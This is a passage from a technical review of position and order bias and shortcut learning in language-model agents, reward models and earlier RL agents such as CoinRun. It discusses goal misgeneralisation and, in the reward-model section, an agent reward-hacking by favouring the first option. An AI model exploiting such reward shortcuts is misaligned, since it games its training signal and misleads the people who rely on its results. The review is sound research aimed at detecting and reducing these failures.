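| Old action despite the new task | Before training | After GRPO | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reward training increased the error in all three environments, so the problem isn't confined to imitation. The increase was largest in WebShop, where supervised training slightly reduced the error. The two kinds of training differed in length and data, so the table can't show which is worse in general.

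A small part of the increase may come from the agent learning to play, since a model that plays badly will seldom take the expert's action, whatever task it is given. A better measure would compare how often the agent takes the action when it is right and when it is wrong. Still, an agent that buys the blue version a third of the time after the user has asked for red has a serious problem, regardless of the baseline.

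How much an edit matters also depends on what it removes. In another test, Liu and colleagues garbled the task description from the start of the game, without allowing questions about it. In ALFWorld they cut it down to keywords, such as "kettle shelf" for putting a kettle on a shelf. The goal was still fairly clear, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate barely changed, from 94.7% to 94.0%. In ScienceWorld they removed information such as which box to use for which result, and the success rate fell from 84.0% to 35.3%. The small drop in ALFWorld therefore doesn't show that the model ignores its task.

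Finally, they changed the GRPO training itself by pairing some of the responses that had scored below average with a similar but different task, and making the model less likely to give them there as well. The share of old actions was then 8.6% in ALFWorld, 1.1% in ScienceWorld and 28.4% in WebShop, lower than with ordinary GRPO but mostly still well above the starting level. Success on types of task that the agents hadn't practised rose by 12.7 points in ALFWorld and by about four in each of the other two. Lack of exposure to changed tasks therefore seems to be part of the problem, but this amount of practice didn't remove it.

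## Order tests on language models, judges and reward models

Language models often favour options in certain positions or with certain letters before anyone trains them as agents, so an agent that favours the top of its action list may not have learned to do so from reward. Researchers usually measure this bias by giving an already trained model the same options in different orders and counting how often its choice changes.

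### Multiple-choice questions in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They used the correct answers to look for the option orders that most helped and most hurt each model. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 normally scored 92.3%, but its score could range from 84.2% to 97.3% depending on the orders chosen. InstructGPT's score could range from 24.6% to 98.7%.

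The much-repeated figure of 75 points is the gap between InstructGPT's best and worst orders. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) wrongly describes it as an improvement that GPT-4 gets from shuffling. An ordinary shuffle mixes good and bad orders and has a much smaller effect. The gap can also be large without any positional bias. Given enough orders, a model that guessed afresh each time would get almost every question right in one order and wrong in another, so its gap would approach 100 points even though it favoured no position.

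Uncertainty seems to play a large part. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. For example, GPT-4 and InstructGPT gave different answers in different orders when asked what most items in shops are "even when they are on sale", with both "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. For over 94% of the questions where order changed the answer, the models indicated that more than one option could well be right, though this figure would be more informative alongside the one for questions where order made no difference.

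Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. With six of them, they moved every right answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% with all the answers at A and fell to 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5-turbo did best with the answers at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%). The favoured letter varied even within a family of models trained on the same data.

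They also tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Assigning the letters to the options in a random order barely changed this (5.1), but removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer reduced it to 1.0, so most of this model's bias came from the letters. Other models still had a clear position bias without letters. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the total bias, perhaps because the two biases had been offsetting each other.

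ALFWorld's list has no letters, so only position bias matters there. Multiple-choice results provide little evidence of how strong that bias will be, because it was smaller and less regular than letter bias in these tests.

### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues also introduced PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the model's answers. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option it labels.

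Take the dirty mug again, with the options "clean the mug" and "put the mug on the shelf". Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Order | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A. clean, B. shelf | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A. shelf, B. clean | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model answers A both times. PriDe takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the two orders, which is √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.849 for A and √(0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.141 for B. Each option has appeared next to each letter once, so the effect of the options' content cancels out. Scaling the two values to add up to 1 gives a prior of 0.857 for A and 0.143 for B.

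In the second order, dividing by the model's preference for each letter gives 0.8 / 0.857 ≈ 0.93 for A and 0.2 / 0.143 ≈ 1.4 for B, which scale to 0.4 and 0.6. Without its preference for A, the model would choose to clean the mug. The first order also gives 0.6 for cleaning.

Asking every question in several orders takes a lot of computation, so PriDe does it for only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and uses the sample's average prior to correct the rest. If the model then gives A a probability of 0.75 on a new question asked in only one order, the corrected answer is B, with a probability of about 0.67. This works because a model's prior is fairly similar across subjects. PriDe mostly changes answers the model was unsure about.

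The prior also includes any position bias, because A is always the first option. This doesn't affect the correction, but it means PriDe can't show which bias a model has. PriDe would also be awkward to use on a text-acting agent, whose list may have twelve actions at one step and forty at the next, because there is no fixed set of slots to estimate a prior for.

Jeong and colleagues instead estimate a model's preferences with prompts that have no content, so the model can choose only by position. They also tested models on MMLU questions with the right answers only in the positions each model favours least. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy then fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. This loss is about as large as the effects that Zheng and colleagues found, but this model, too, is now old.

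### Tools that do the same job

A model can answer well and still have a strong position bias, because position rarely changes its choice when one option is clearly better. In the earlier two-weight example, suppose the position weight *b* is 1. If the agent can't read the options at all, it is right 73% of the time when the right option is first and 27% when it is second, a gap of 46 points. If it reads well (kc = 4), the figures are 99.3% and 95.3%, a gap of only four points. The position weight is the same in both cases, and if the two options were equally good, the agent would still take the first one 73% of the time.

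Agents often have to choose between options that are about equally good. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) put together ten groups of five online tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. The tools within a group all did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. The models could reason briefly before calling a tool. Each request ran five times, with the list rotated so that each tool appeared once in each position.

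The measure of position bias is the total variation distance between a model's choices and an even split:

δ = ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/5|,

where P_i is how often the model chooses place *i*. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always takes the same place. The scores ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.31, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.33 and GPT-4.1 mini at 0.42. If a model favoured one place and treated the others equally, a score of 0.50 would mean choosing that place about 70% of the time, and 0.17 would mean about 37%.

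Position bias was usually strong when a model had no favourite tool and weak when it had one. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool stands out. That is plausible, but the measure would produce some of this pattern anyway. A model that always calls the same tool chooses each position equally often over the five rotations, so it scores 0 for position bias even if it would rely on position to choose between equally attractive tools.

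A model's preference for a tool can also come from its training data. Further pre-training of Qwen3-8B on text full of one tool's description made the model favour that provider more. Shuffling the list wouldn't remove this preference, because it doesn't depend on the tool's position.

### Shopping from a list

A shopping agent that takes the first product listed may pay too much, whereas taking the first of five equivalent tools is unfair to the other providers but usually does the user no harm. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of eight products, shuffling their order and randomly varying their prices, ratings, review counts and badges such as "Sponsored". Most of the trials used pictures of a web page, but they repeated them with a plain text list, which is closer to what an agent that acts on text sees.

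They then fitted a statistical model that scores each product by adding contributions from its features and its place in the list. For Claude Sonnet 4, being first instead of last added 2.01 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^2.01 ≈ 7.5. With eight identical products, Claude would pick the first about 30% of the time and the last about 4%, compared with 27% and 9% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third place, at about 22%.

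Position could outweigh differences in price as well as break ties. Each unit of log price lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 2.575, so moving a product from last place to first offset a price e^(2.01/2.575) ≈ 2.2 times as high. For GPT-4.1, first place offset a price about 1.6 times as high.

Allouah and colleagues also told the models in one version of the prompt not to be influenced by position, and in another they added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how many times higher the odds of being chosen were in a model's favoured place than in last place.

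| Model and favoured place | Ordinary prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, first | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, first | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, third | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Giving the models something definite to look for reduced the effect much more than telling them to be fair, which again suggests that position matters most when the other reasons for a choice are weak. The Gemini figures come from 800 choices instead of 4,000, so they are less certain.

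The direction of a model's position bias can change with an update. In the web-page trials, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of products, and the official release favoured the top row. A developer who corrects for the bias measured in one version could make the bias worse in the next.

A preference for the top of a list can be reasonable. Real shops and search engines usually put better matches first, so position is often useful evidence, and a model could have learned this from ordinary text. Position was uninformative in these trials only because the order was random.

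The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's strongest. Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models, so the effects may have shrunk since. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the best models available in mid-2025, preferred the first position more strongly than the other two shopping agents did.

### Reversing the moves in a game

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested for order effects in games, where a choice also affects what happens next. They had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker. The prompt listed the legal moves at each decision. They replayed 100 hands from each of five random seeds with the list reversed and compared the models' choices in the same situation.

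To give the results a scale, they describe a reference agent that always takes the first move listed. It bets when the list is "bet, pass" and passes when the list is "pass, bet". Reversing the list changes its action every time, so its distance between the two versions is 1. An agent that ignores the order has a distance of 0. The three models scored 0.21, 0.27 and 0.19, much closer to ignoring the order than to choosing by position.

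The comparison also shows what replaced the original choice when it changed. These are the shares of decision points, pooled over the five games:

| Model | Same action | Same position | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The results differ widely between games, which the pooled figures don't show. In Liar's Dice, where players bid on hidden dice, Qwen kept the same action 76% of the time when the list of actions was reversed, but OLMo did so only 16% of the time and Mistral only 8%. At 76% of decision points for OLMo and 90% for Mistral, the new choice matched neither the old action nor the old position. The bids form a long list with a natural order, so reversing it may have disrupted these models' choices. In two of the other games, the results rest on only 2 to 12 decision points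 per model, too few to show much.

A test that only counted changed choices would have made OLMo and Mistral appear to choose by position in Liar's Dice. An agent choosing from three dozen household actions may be closer to this case than to that of a poker player with two or three moves, so a different choice after reordering isn't enough to show that the agent chooses by position.

A model that chooses the same action in both orders isn't necessarily playing well. Mistral did so at all 177 decision points compared in Leduc poker, but its choice there never depended on its cards when the legal moves were the same. OLMo was equally consistent in Kuhn poker and also ignored its cards there. Both scored perfectly on the reordering test because they repeated the name of an action whatever cards they held.

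Part of this rigidity came from running the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference looks like a fixed rule. At temperature 0.2, OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker did vary with its cards. Kingston and colleagues didn't train any of the models on the games, so rewards from the games didn't cause the models' preference for certain actions or their smaller tendency to choose by position.

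### Bias in the reward

Position bias can affect the model that assigns the reward as well as the model that chooses. To save human effort, trainers often use a language model as a judge that compares two answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias among the known weaknesses of such feedback. GPT-4, for instance, tended to favour the answer from "Assistant 1". Zheng and colleagues point out that this could be a preference for the number 1 or for the answer it read first.

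A judge's position bias makes the reward less accurate, but it doesn't easily teach an agent a shortcut, because the agent can't choose where the trainer puts its answer. If the trainer randomises the order, the bias only adds noise. If the agent's answers always come first and the judge favours that position, their rewards all rise by a similar amount, and GRPO removes most of that rise when it subtracts the group's average. If the bias is so strong that every answer wins, the agent learns nothing from the group because the rewards are all the same.

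A list of options inside the prompt is more dangerous, since the agent can see which option is first and choose it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *One Bias After Another* using reward models, networks that give answers scores meant to reflect human preferences. They put the correct option in each position from A to D and measured how often the reward model scored it highest.

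All five reward models had a position bias. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points, before and after an attempt to remove the bias.

| Reward model | School maths, before | School maths, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
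| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The bias was small on MMLU for the newer models and larger in maths. Skywork-Llama-8B was the top model on a public leaderboard of reward models at the time. When the options were part of an ordinary sentence, without letter labels, its accuracy on school maths differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last.

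To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues looked for it in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. They averaged this representation over answers at one position, did the same for answers at other positions, and took the difference as the direction that encodes position. If **h** is the representation and **p** is that direction with length 1, the corrected version is

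**h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**,

which leaves everything except the part of **h** that lies along **p**.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for position and one for quality, and the score is the quality number plus half the position number. A wrong answer listed first has the representation (2, 4) and scores 5. The right answer, listed last, has (−1, 5) and scores 4.5, so the wrong answer wins. Removing the position direction sets the first number to 0 in both representations. The wrong answer then scores 4 and the right answer wins with 5.

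In the real models, the correction worked very well for DeBERTa in maths and modestly or not at all for the others. In a few tests the bias grew. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B's spread on another set of tasks rose from 6.1 to 7.5 points. Some reward models may encode position along several directions, so removing the ones found would leave the rest in place. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly after the correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

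Fein and colleagues didn't train an agent with these reward models, so their results don't show how much of the bias an agent would learn. If an agent did learn to favour the first option, that would be reward hacking in the narrow sense, and a better reward would fix it, unlike with the always-A questions. In ALFWorld, a program checks whether the agent has finished the task, so the agent can't learn position bias from a reward model.

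### Copying the most frequent action

Once an agent has acted for a while, its prompt also contains its earlier actions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tests language models on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average payoffs. One failure it describes is frequency bias, in which the model repeats the action that occurs most often in the prompt even when that action's reward is low.

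Suppose the history shows that the agent has pressed button 1 eight times for about 2 points each and button 2 once for 5 points. A model with frequency bias presses button 1, while a greedy model presses button 2, which has the highest average reward so far, and never tries button 3. Gemma 2 2B had a strong frequency bias, and its confidence in an action rose the more often that action appeared. The larger Gemma 2 27B chose the most frequent action in only 14% of cases, but it was very greedy.

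*LLMs are Greedy Agents* suggests that frequency bias comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, and that reinforcement learning could counter it. Ordinary text is repetitive, so copying is often a good way to predict the next word. In an agent, frequency bias could also make a position bias worse. If the agent takes the first option a few times because it is first, that action becomes the most frequent one in its history, and frequency bias then makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

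The effect of reinforcement learning on such a habit depends on how much reward the agent loses by following it. In the button example, copying earns 2 points and the alternative earns 5, so training discourages copying as long as the agent sometimes tries button 2. A model that has become nearly certain of button 1 will rarely try button 2, so the correction will be slow.

Training puts no pressure on an agent to change a habit that doesn't reduce its reward. For example, an agent that starts out choosing the first of five equivalent tools 70% of the time would get the same reward from any of the others. If the most frequent or the first action also tends to be the right one during training, reward will strengthen a habit that the model already had.

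### An order effect is not yet a learned shortcut

None of these order tests followed a model through reinforcement learning on the task where its bias appeared. They show which preferences a model may bring to agent training, but not that a reward taught it to use position. Commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 had also been through several kinds of training before anyone tested them, so testing the finished model can't show which kind produced the preference.

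To see what agent training added, researchers have to test the starting model too. Suppose a trained agent picks the first item in a ten-item list 40% of the time, when chance would be 10%. Most of that bias was already there if the starting model picked the first item 35% of the time, but it arose during training if the starting model did so only 10% of the time.

The before-and-after test should include some choices between equally good actions, where better reading can't hide a preference for the first option. Training usually makes an agent better at reading, and on prompts with a clear right action, this shrinks the effect of order even if the preference stays the same, as in the example with a position weight of 1.

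## Earlier evidence from video games and text classifiers

Before language-model agents became common, researchers studied shortcuts in video-game agents and text classifiers. Current studies take many of their methods from this work, such as training with a cue in a fixed place and then moving it. Not all of the older results apply to agents that act on text, because some depend on how the earlier systems learned.

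### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was confounded, like the one for the always-A questions, because going right and going to the coin had always earned the same amount in training.

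The agent's score hides much of this failure because a moved coin is often in the agent's path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the training, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) made the coin invisible to their own version of the agent, its reward hardly changed. Success rates on shuffled action lists need a similar baseline, since an agent that always takes the first of two options is right half the time.

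"Run to the end of the level" doesn't quite describe the shortcut either, because when Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Agents trained with GRPO have no value network, so they can't have this mismatch between behavior and value estimates. But their shortcuts are just as easy to misname, as with the models that might have learned either the letter A or the first position.

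### How many exceptions it took

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often its position was random, the less often the trained agents ran past it to the end. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) estimated from the published graph that random placement 2% of the time cut these failures by a factor of three. The commenter also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often, so not all of the avoided failures became successes.

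Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved. When they placed it 80%, 90% or 100% of the way through the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Most of those levels broke the old rule that the coin is at the end, but only slightly.

Shuffling 2% of action lists may not be enough. In the tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues, the cue still caused needless searches when 20% of the examples with the cue broke the pattern. One likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that a CoinRun agent that always goes right bumps into more than half of the moved coins, so it earns reward for reaching them before it has learned to look for them. An agent that almost always answers "1" is rewarded by chance far less often. A coin is also easier to recognise than the right action in a paragraph of text.

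### Which cue the agent picks up

Sometimes a target has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, which suggests that such agents prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents and found that they had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference.

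Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so the preference also depends on the set-up. They trained 298 agents, many of them in two stages with a different target in each. Features of the first target still attracted the agents after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second target's new features. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

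This is consistent with the maths models, which kept choosing A after retraining on shuffled questions. It also gives some support to the suspicion that their letter-only first stage did lasting damage. But the maze agents were small image networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model already has preferences when agent training begins. At most, the maze results suggest that those preferences could persist as the effects of a first training stage do.

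### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer, whose readings correlated with progress through the level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the same training reward of 5,000 as one that saw the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one kind of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are larger than the spread of about 40 between runs, but small compared with the gap to the training reward. The clouds and textures in the background also move as Sonic advances, so covering the scoreboard left other cues on the screen.

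They describe what an agent sees as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where *s* is the true state of the game, *f* gives the features that mean the same in every level, *g* gives those that change with the level θ, and *h* combines the two into an image. Suppose the right action is a number *x*, and in the training level both *f* and *g* happen to equal *x*. Then the policy

action = α · f + (1 − α) · g

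is perfect in training for every value of α. If *g* is 10 too high in a new level, a policy with α = 0.5 is off by 5. For a simple linear version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights never removes the part that depends on *g*.

In a text game, *f* would include what is on the table, and the order of the action list would ideally belong in *g*. But ALFWorld sorts its list by the same rule in the training games and the test games, so order behaves like part of *f*. The standard test on unseen games changes the rooms but not this rule, so an agent can follow the order without being penalised.

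### Copying the previous action

An agent that learns by imitation can confuse the effects of an action with its causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives the car, it fails to brake because the light stays off until the brakes are applied.

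To reproduce this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. In Pong, agents given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier driving experiment, in which a network with access to the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without, but on the road covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

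*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The problem has no general solution yet. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each case has needed its own fix or the resource-intensive method of repeatedly asking the expert what to do. It adds that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

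Text-acting agents that learn from recordings before they train on reward can pick up the same habit, which would add to the frequency bias described earlier. Reward training should weaken the habit where copying leads to failure. De Haan and colleagues use reward to correct it. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, run it in the environment with different subsets visible, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. A policy that waits for the brake light does badly in this test, but one that takes the first option would pass if the right option always came first.

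### Easier games that agents fail

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained Atari agents on simplified games. In Freeway, they stopped all the cars, which makes crossing the road trivial. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried a variation. They did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard designs, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

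The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from Pong, where the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. Agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently, even though the ball is still in view. Maps of the image regions that influenced the agent had seemed reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, but they didn't show how the agent used them.

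The other games are weaker evidence. Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent that fails an easier version of a game must have learned the wrong thing, but the agent may fail because it has never seen a road full of stationary cars. Human players have seen one and can use that knowledge. Audits that blank out room descriptions have the same problem, although a pretrained language model has read about far more situations than an Atari agent has seen. A comparable test for an agent that acts on text would delete some wrong actions from the list, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong and changes the position of the right action. A lower score would suggest that the agent had relied on position or on the deleted lines.

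### Answers in the first sentence

The closest counterpart in research on text classifiers is *Look at the First Sentence* (2020), which studies models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. In SQuAD, a large set of such questions, 28,263 of the 87,599 training answers are in the first sentence. The researchers trained models on those questions alone, then tested them on a set that also included questions with answers elsewhere. A model that looked only in the first sentence could answer at most 34% of the ordinary test questions correctly. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages restored most of the performance lost through the restricted training.

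These models output a position, so they resemble an agent that answers with an option's number more than one that writes out a command. They also learned from fixed answers instead of rewards, which matters for the paper's other remedy, a separate bias model that predicts the answer from position alone. During training, the system multiplies the bias model's probabilities by the main model's, so the main model only has to learn what position can't predict. At test time, the system uses only the main model.

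Suppose the two-option agent from the theory section sees the right option first 90% of the time, and the bias model gives the first option a probability of 0.9. The main model starts by giving both options equal probability. When the first option is right, supervised training pushes the main model's position weight up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and when the second is right, it pushes the weight down by 0.9. The average push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the main model doesn't learn to favor either position.

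The cancellation fails when the model is trained on reward instead of the right answer. Both pushes are then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the average push towards position is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.09 = 0.072. For text with a readability of 0.2, the push towards content is 0.018. Position still gains four times as fast as content, the same ratio as without the bias model, and both gain more slowly. A developer would have to change the training objective to get the benefit seen in supervised training. Even supervised training fails if the right option always comes first, because a perfect bias model leaves the main model nothing to learn.

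### Judging half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses, and it did well because the people who wrote them had left clues in their wording. Words such as "not" and "nobody", for example, are common in contradictions. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one writer contradicted it by saying that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks".

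Examples written by language models also contain such clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on them too. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on human-written ones, so different models' examples seem to contain similar clues. If a language model writes an agent's training games, test games from another model may contain the same clues.

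A bias model can help here too, though an ordinary test may barely show the benefit. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing the correction changed accuracy on SNLI, a standard inference test, by only 0.20 points. The test contains the same clues as the training data, so a model that uses them loses little accuracy.

The hypothesis-only test applies almost unchanged to text-acting agents. Chen and Chen's script that solves ALFWorld from the action list is one such baseline. Its result has a slightly different meaning, because a hypothesis alone should never determine the answer, while an action list may legitimately tell the agent what is in the room.

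### Four groups of options

An average error rate can hide a shortcut that fails on a small part of the data. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each offer two options, that the right option comes first in 900 of them, and that an agent makes an error whenever it picks a wrong option or fails to pick a right one.

| Group of options | Number | Error if the agent takes the first option | Error if the agent misreads one prompt in five |
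|---|---|---|---|
| First and right | 900 | 0% | 20% |
| First and wrong | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Second and right | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Second and wrong | 900 | 0% | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 10% | 20% |

The shortcut wins on average error but has a worst-group error of 100%, against 20% for the agent that reads. GroupDRO, the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average:

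minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for its average loss on group *g*. A large network can satisfy this in training by memorising the 100 exceptional prompts and still fail on new ones, so the method needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a group with many wrong labels can dominate the training. In a text game, tasks that the agent can't yet solve could have a similar effect. The trainer must also know which group each example belongs to, and if the right option always comes first, two of the four groups are empty.

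Invariant risk minimisation compares several training environments instead. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in all of them. Suppose the right option comes first 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in another, while reading gives the right answer 80% of the time in both. The best use of position then differs between environments but the best use of reading doesn't, so the method favours reading. Two sets of games with the same alphabetical list would give it no such difference to use. Koch and colleagues suggest that invariant features might reduce goal misgeneralisation but didn't test this, and Armstrong and colleagues cite work on images in which methods for coping with new conditions hardly beat ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines minimax-regret training, a related worst-case idea for games.

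### When the agent makes its own data

The methods used to find shortcuts in video-game agents and text classifiers also work well for agents that act on text. Researchers can move the cue, hide part of the input, or compare the agent with a rule that uses only the cue, regardless of how the agent learned. The remedies, and the amount of each that is needed, carry over less reliably because an agent's behaviour affects which exceptions to the shortcut it encounters during training, whereas a classifier's training set is fixed.

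Shah and colleagues show this with a small game in which agents collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, learned to go for shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting the now useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include the period after the monsters are gone, did not make this mistake. A text-acting agent trained only on short games could fail in the same way, so it makes sense to test it on longer ones.

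The four-group table also treats every choice as either right or wrong. But an agent in a household game can make dozens of needless moves and still finish, and GRPO then reinforces those moves along with the useful ones. The agent may also find a mug by luck in the first cabinet listed. GroupDRO can't count either case as an error unless someone first works out which actions helped.

Rare mistakes can add up over an episode. An agent that wrongly follows list order at 2% of its steps completes ten steps without such a mistake about 82% of the time.

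## Trials of randomisation: shuffled options, varied prompts and consistency rewards

A developer who doesn't want an agent to follow list order can vary the order during training in several ways, which have different effects.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each example once | The link between position and the right answer across the training set | Any position bias the model already had, and the chance to memorise where each example's answer stands |
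| Show each example in several orders | That link, and any fixed place for a particular example's answer | Any position bias the model already had |
| Reward the same choice in every order | Part of the old bias, because choosing by position now costs reward | Habits based on content, such as choosing the longest option |

A single shuffle leaves only a small imbalance. In 500 two-option prompts, the right option will usually come first between 46% and 54% of the time. The larger problem is an agent's existing habit of choosing by position. As the theory section explained, shuffling gives an agent that can't read the options no reason to rely less on position, and the always-A models of Mishra and colleagues recovered only partly on shuffled questions.

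Rewarding agreement does train against the position habit. When the two-option agent with a position weight of 4 and no ability to read is asked each question in both orders, it chooses the same content in only 2 × 0.982 × 0.018 ≈ 3.5% of pairs, whereas an agent that guessed at random would do so in 50%. If each agreement earns a reward of 1, the gradient on position is about −0.034, compared with zero from shuffling alone. The habit can therefore start to fade before the agent has learned to read. But an agent that always chose the longest option would earn the full agreement reward, so the trainer must also reward correct answers.

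### Five orders for four options

Permutation-aware GRPO, or PA-GRPO, shows the model each example in several orders and also rewards it for choosing the same answer across them. Zheng and colleagues (not the group that introduced PriDe) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to judge which of two answers was better and to answer four-option questions. The training set contained only examples on which Llama-3.1-8B had changed its choice when the order changed.

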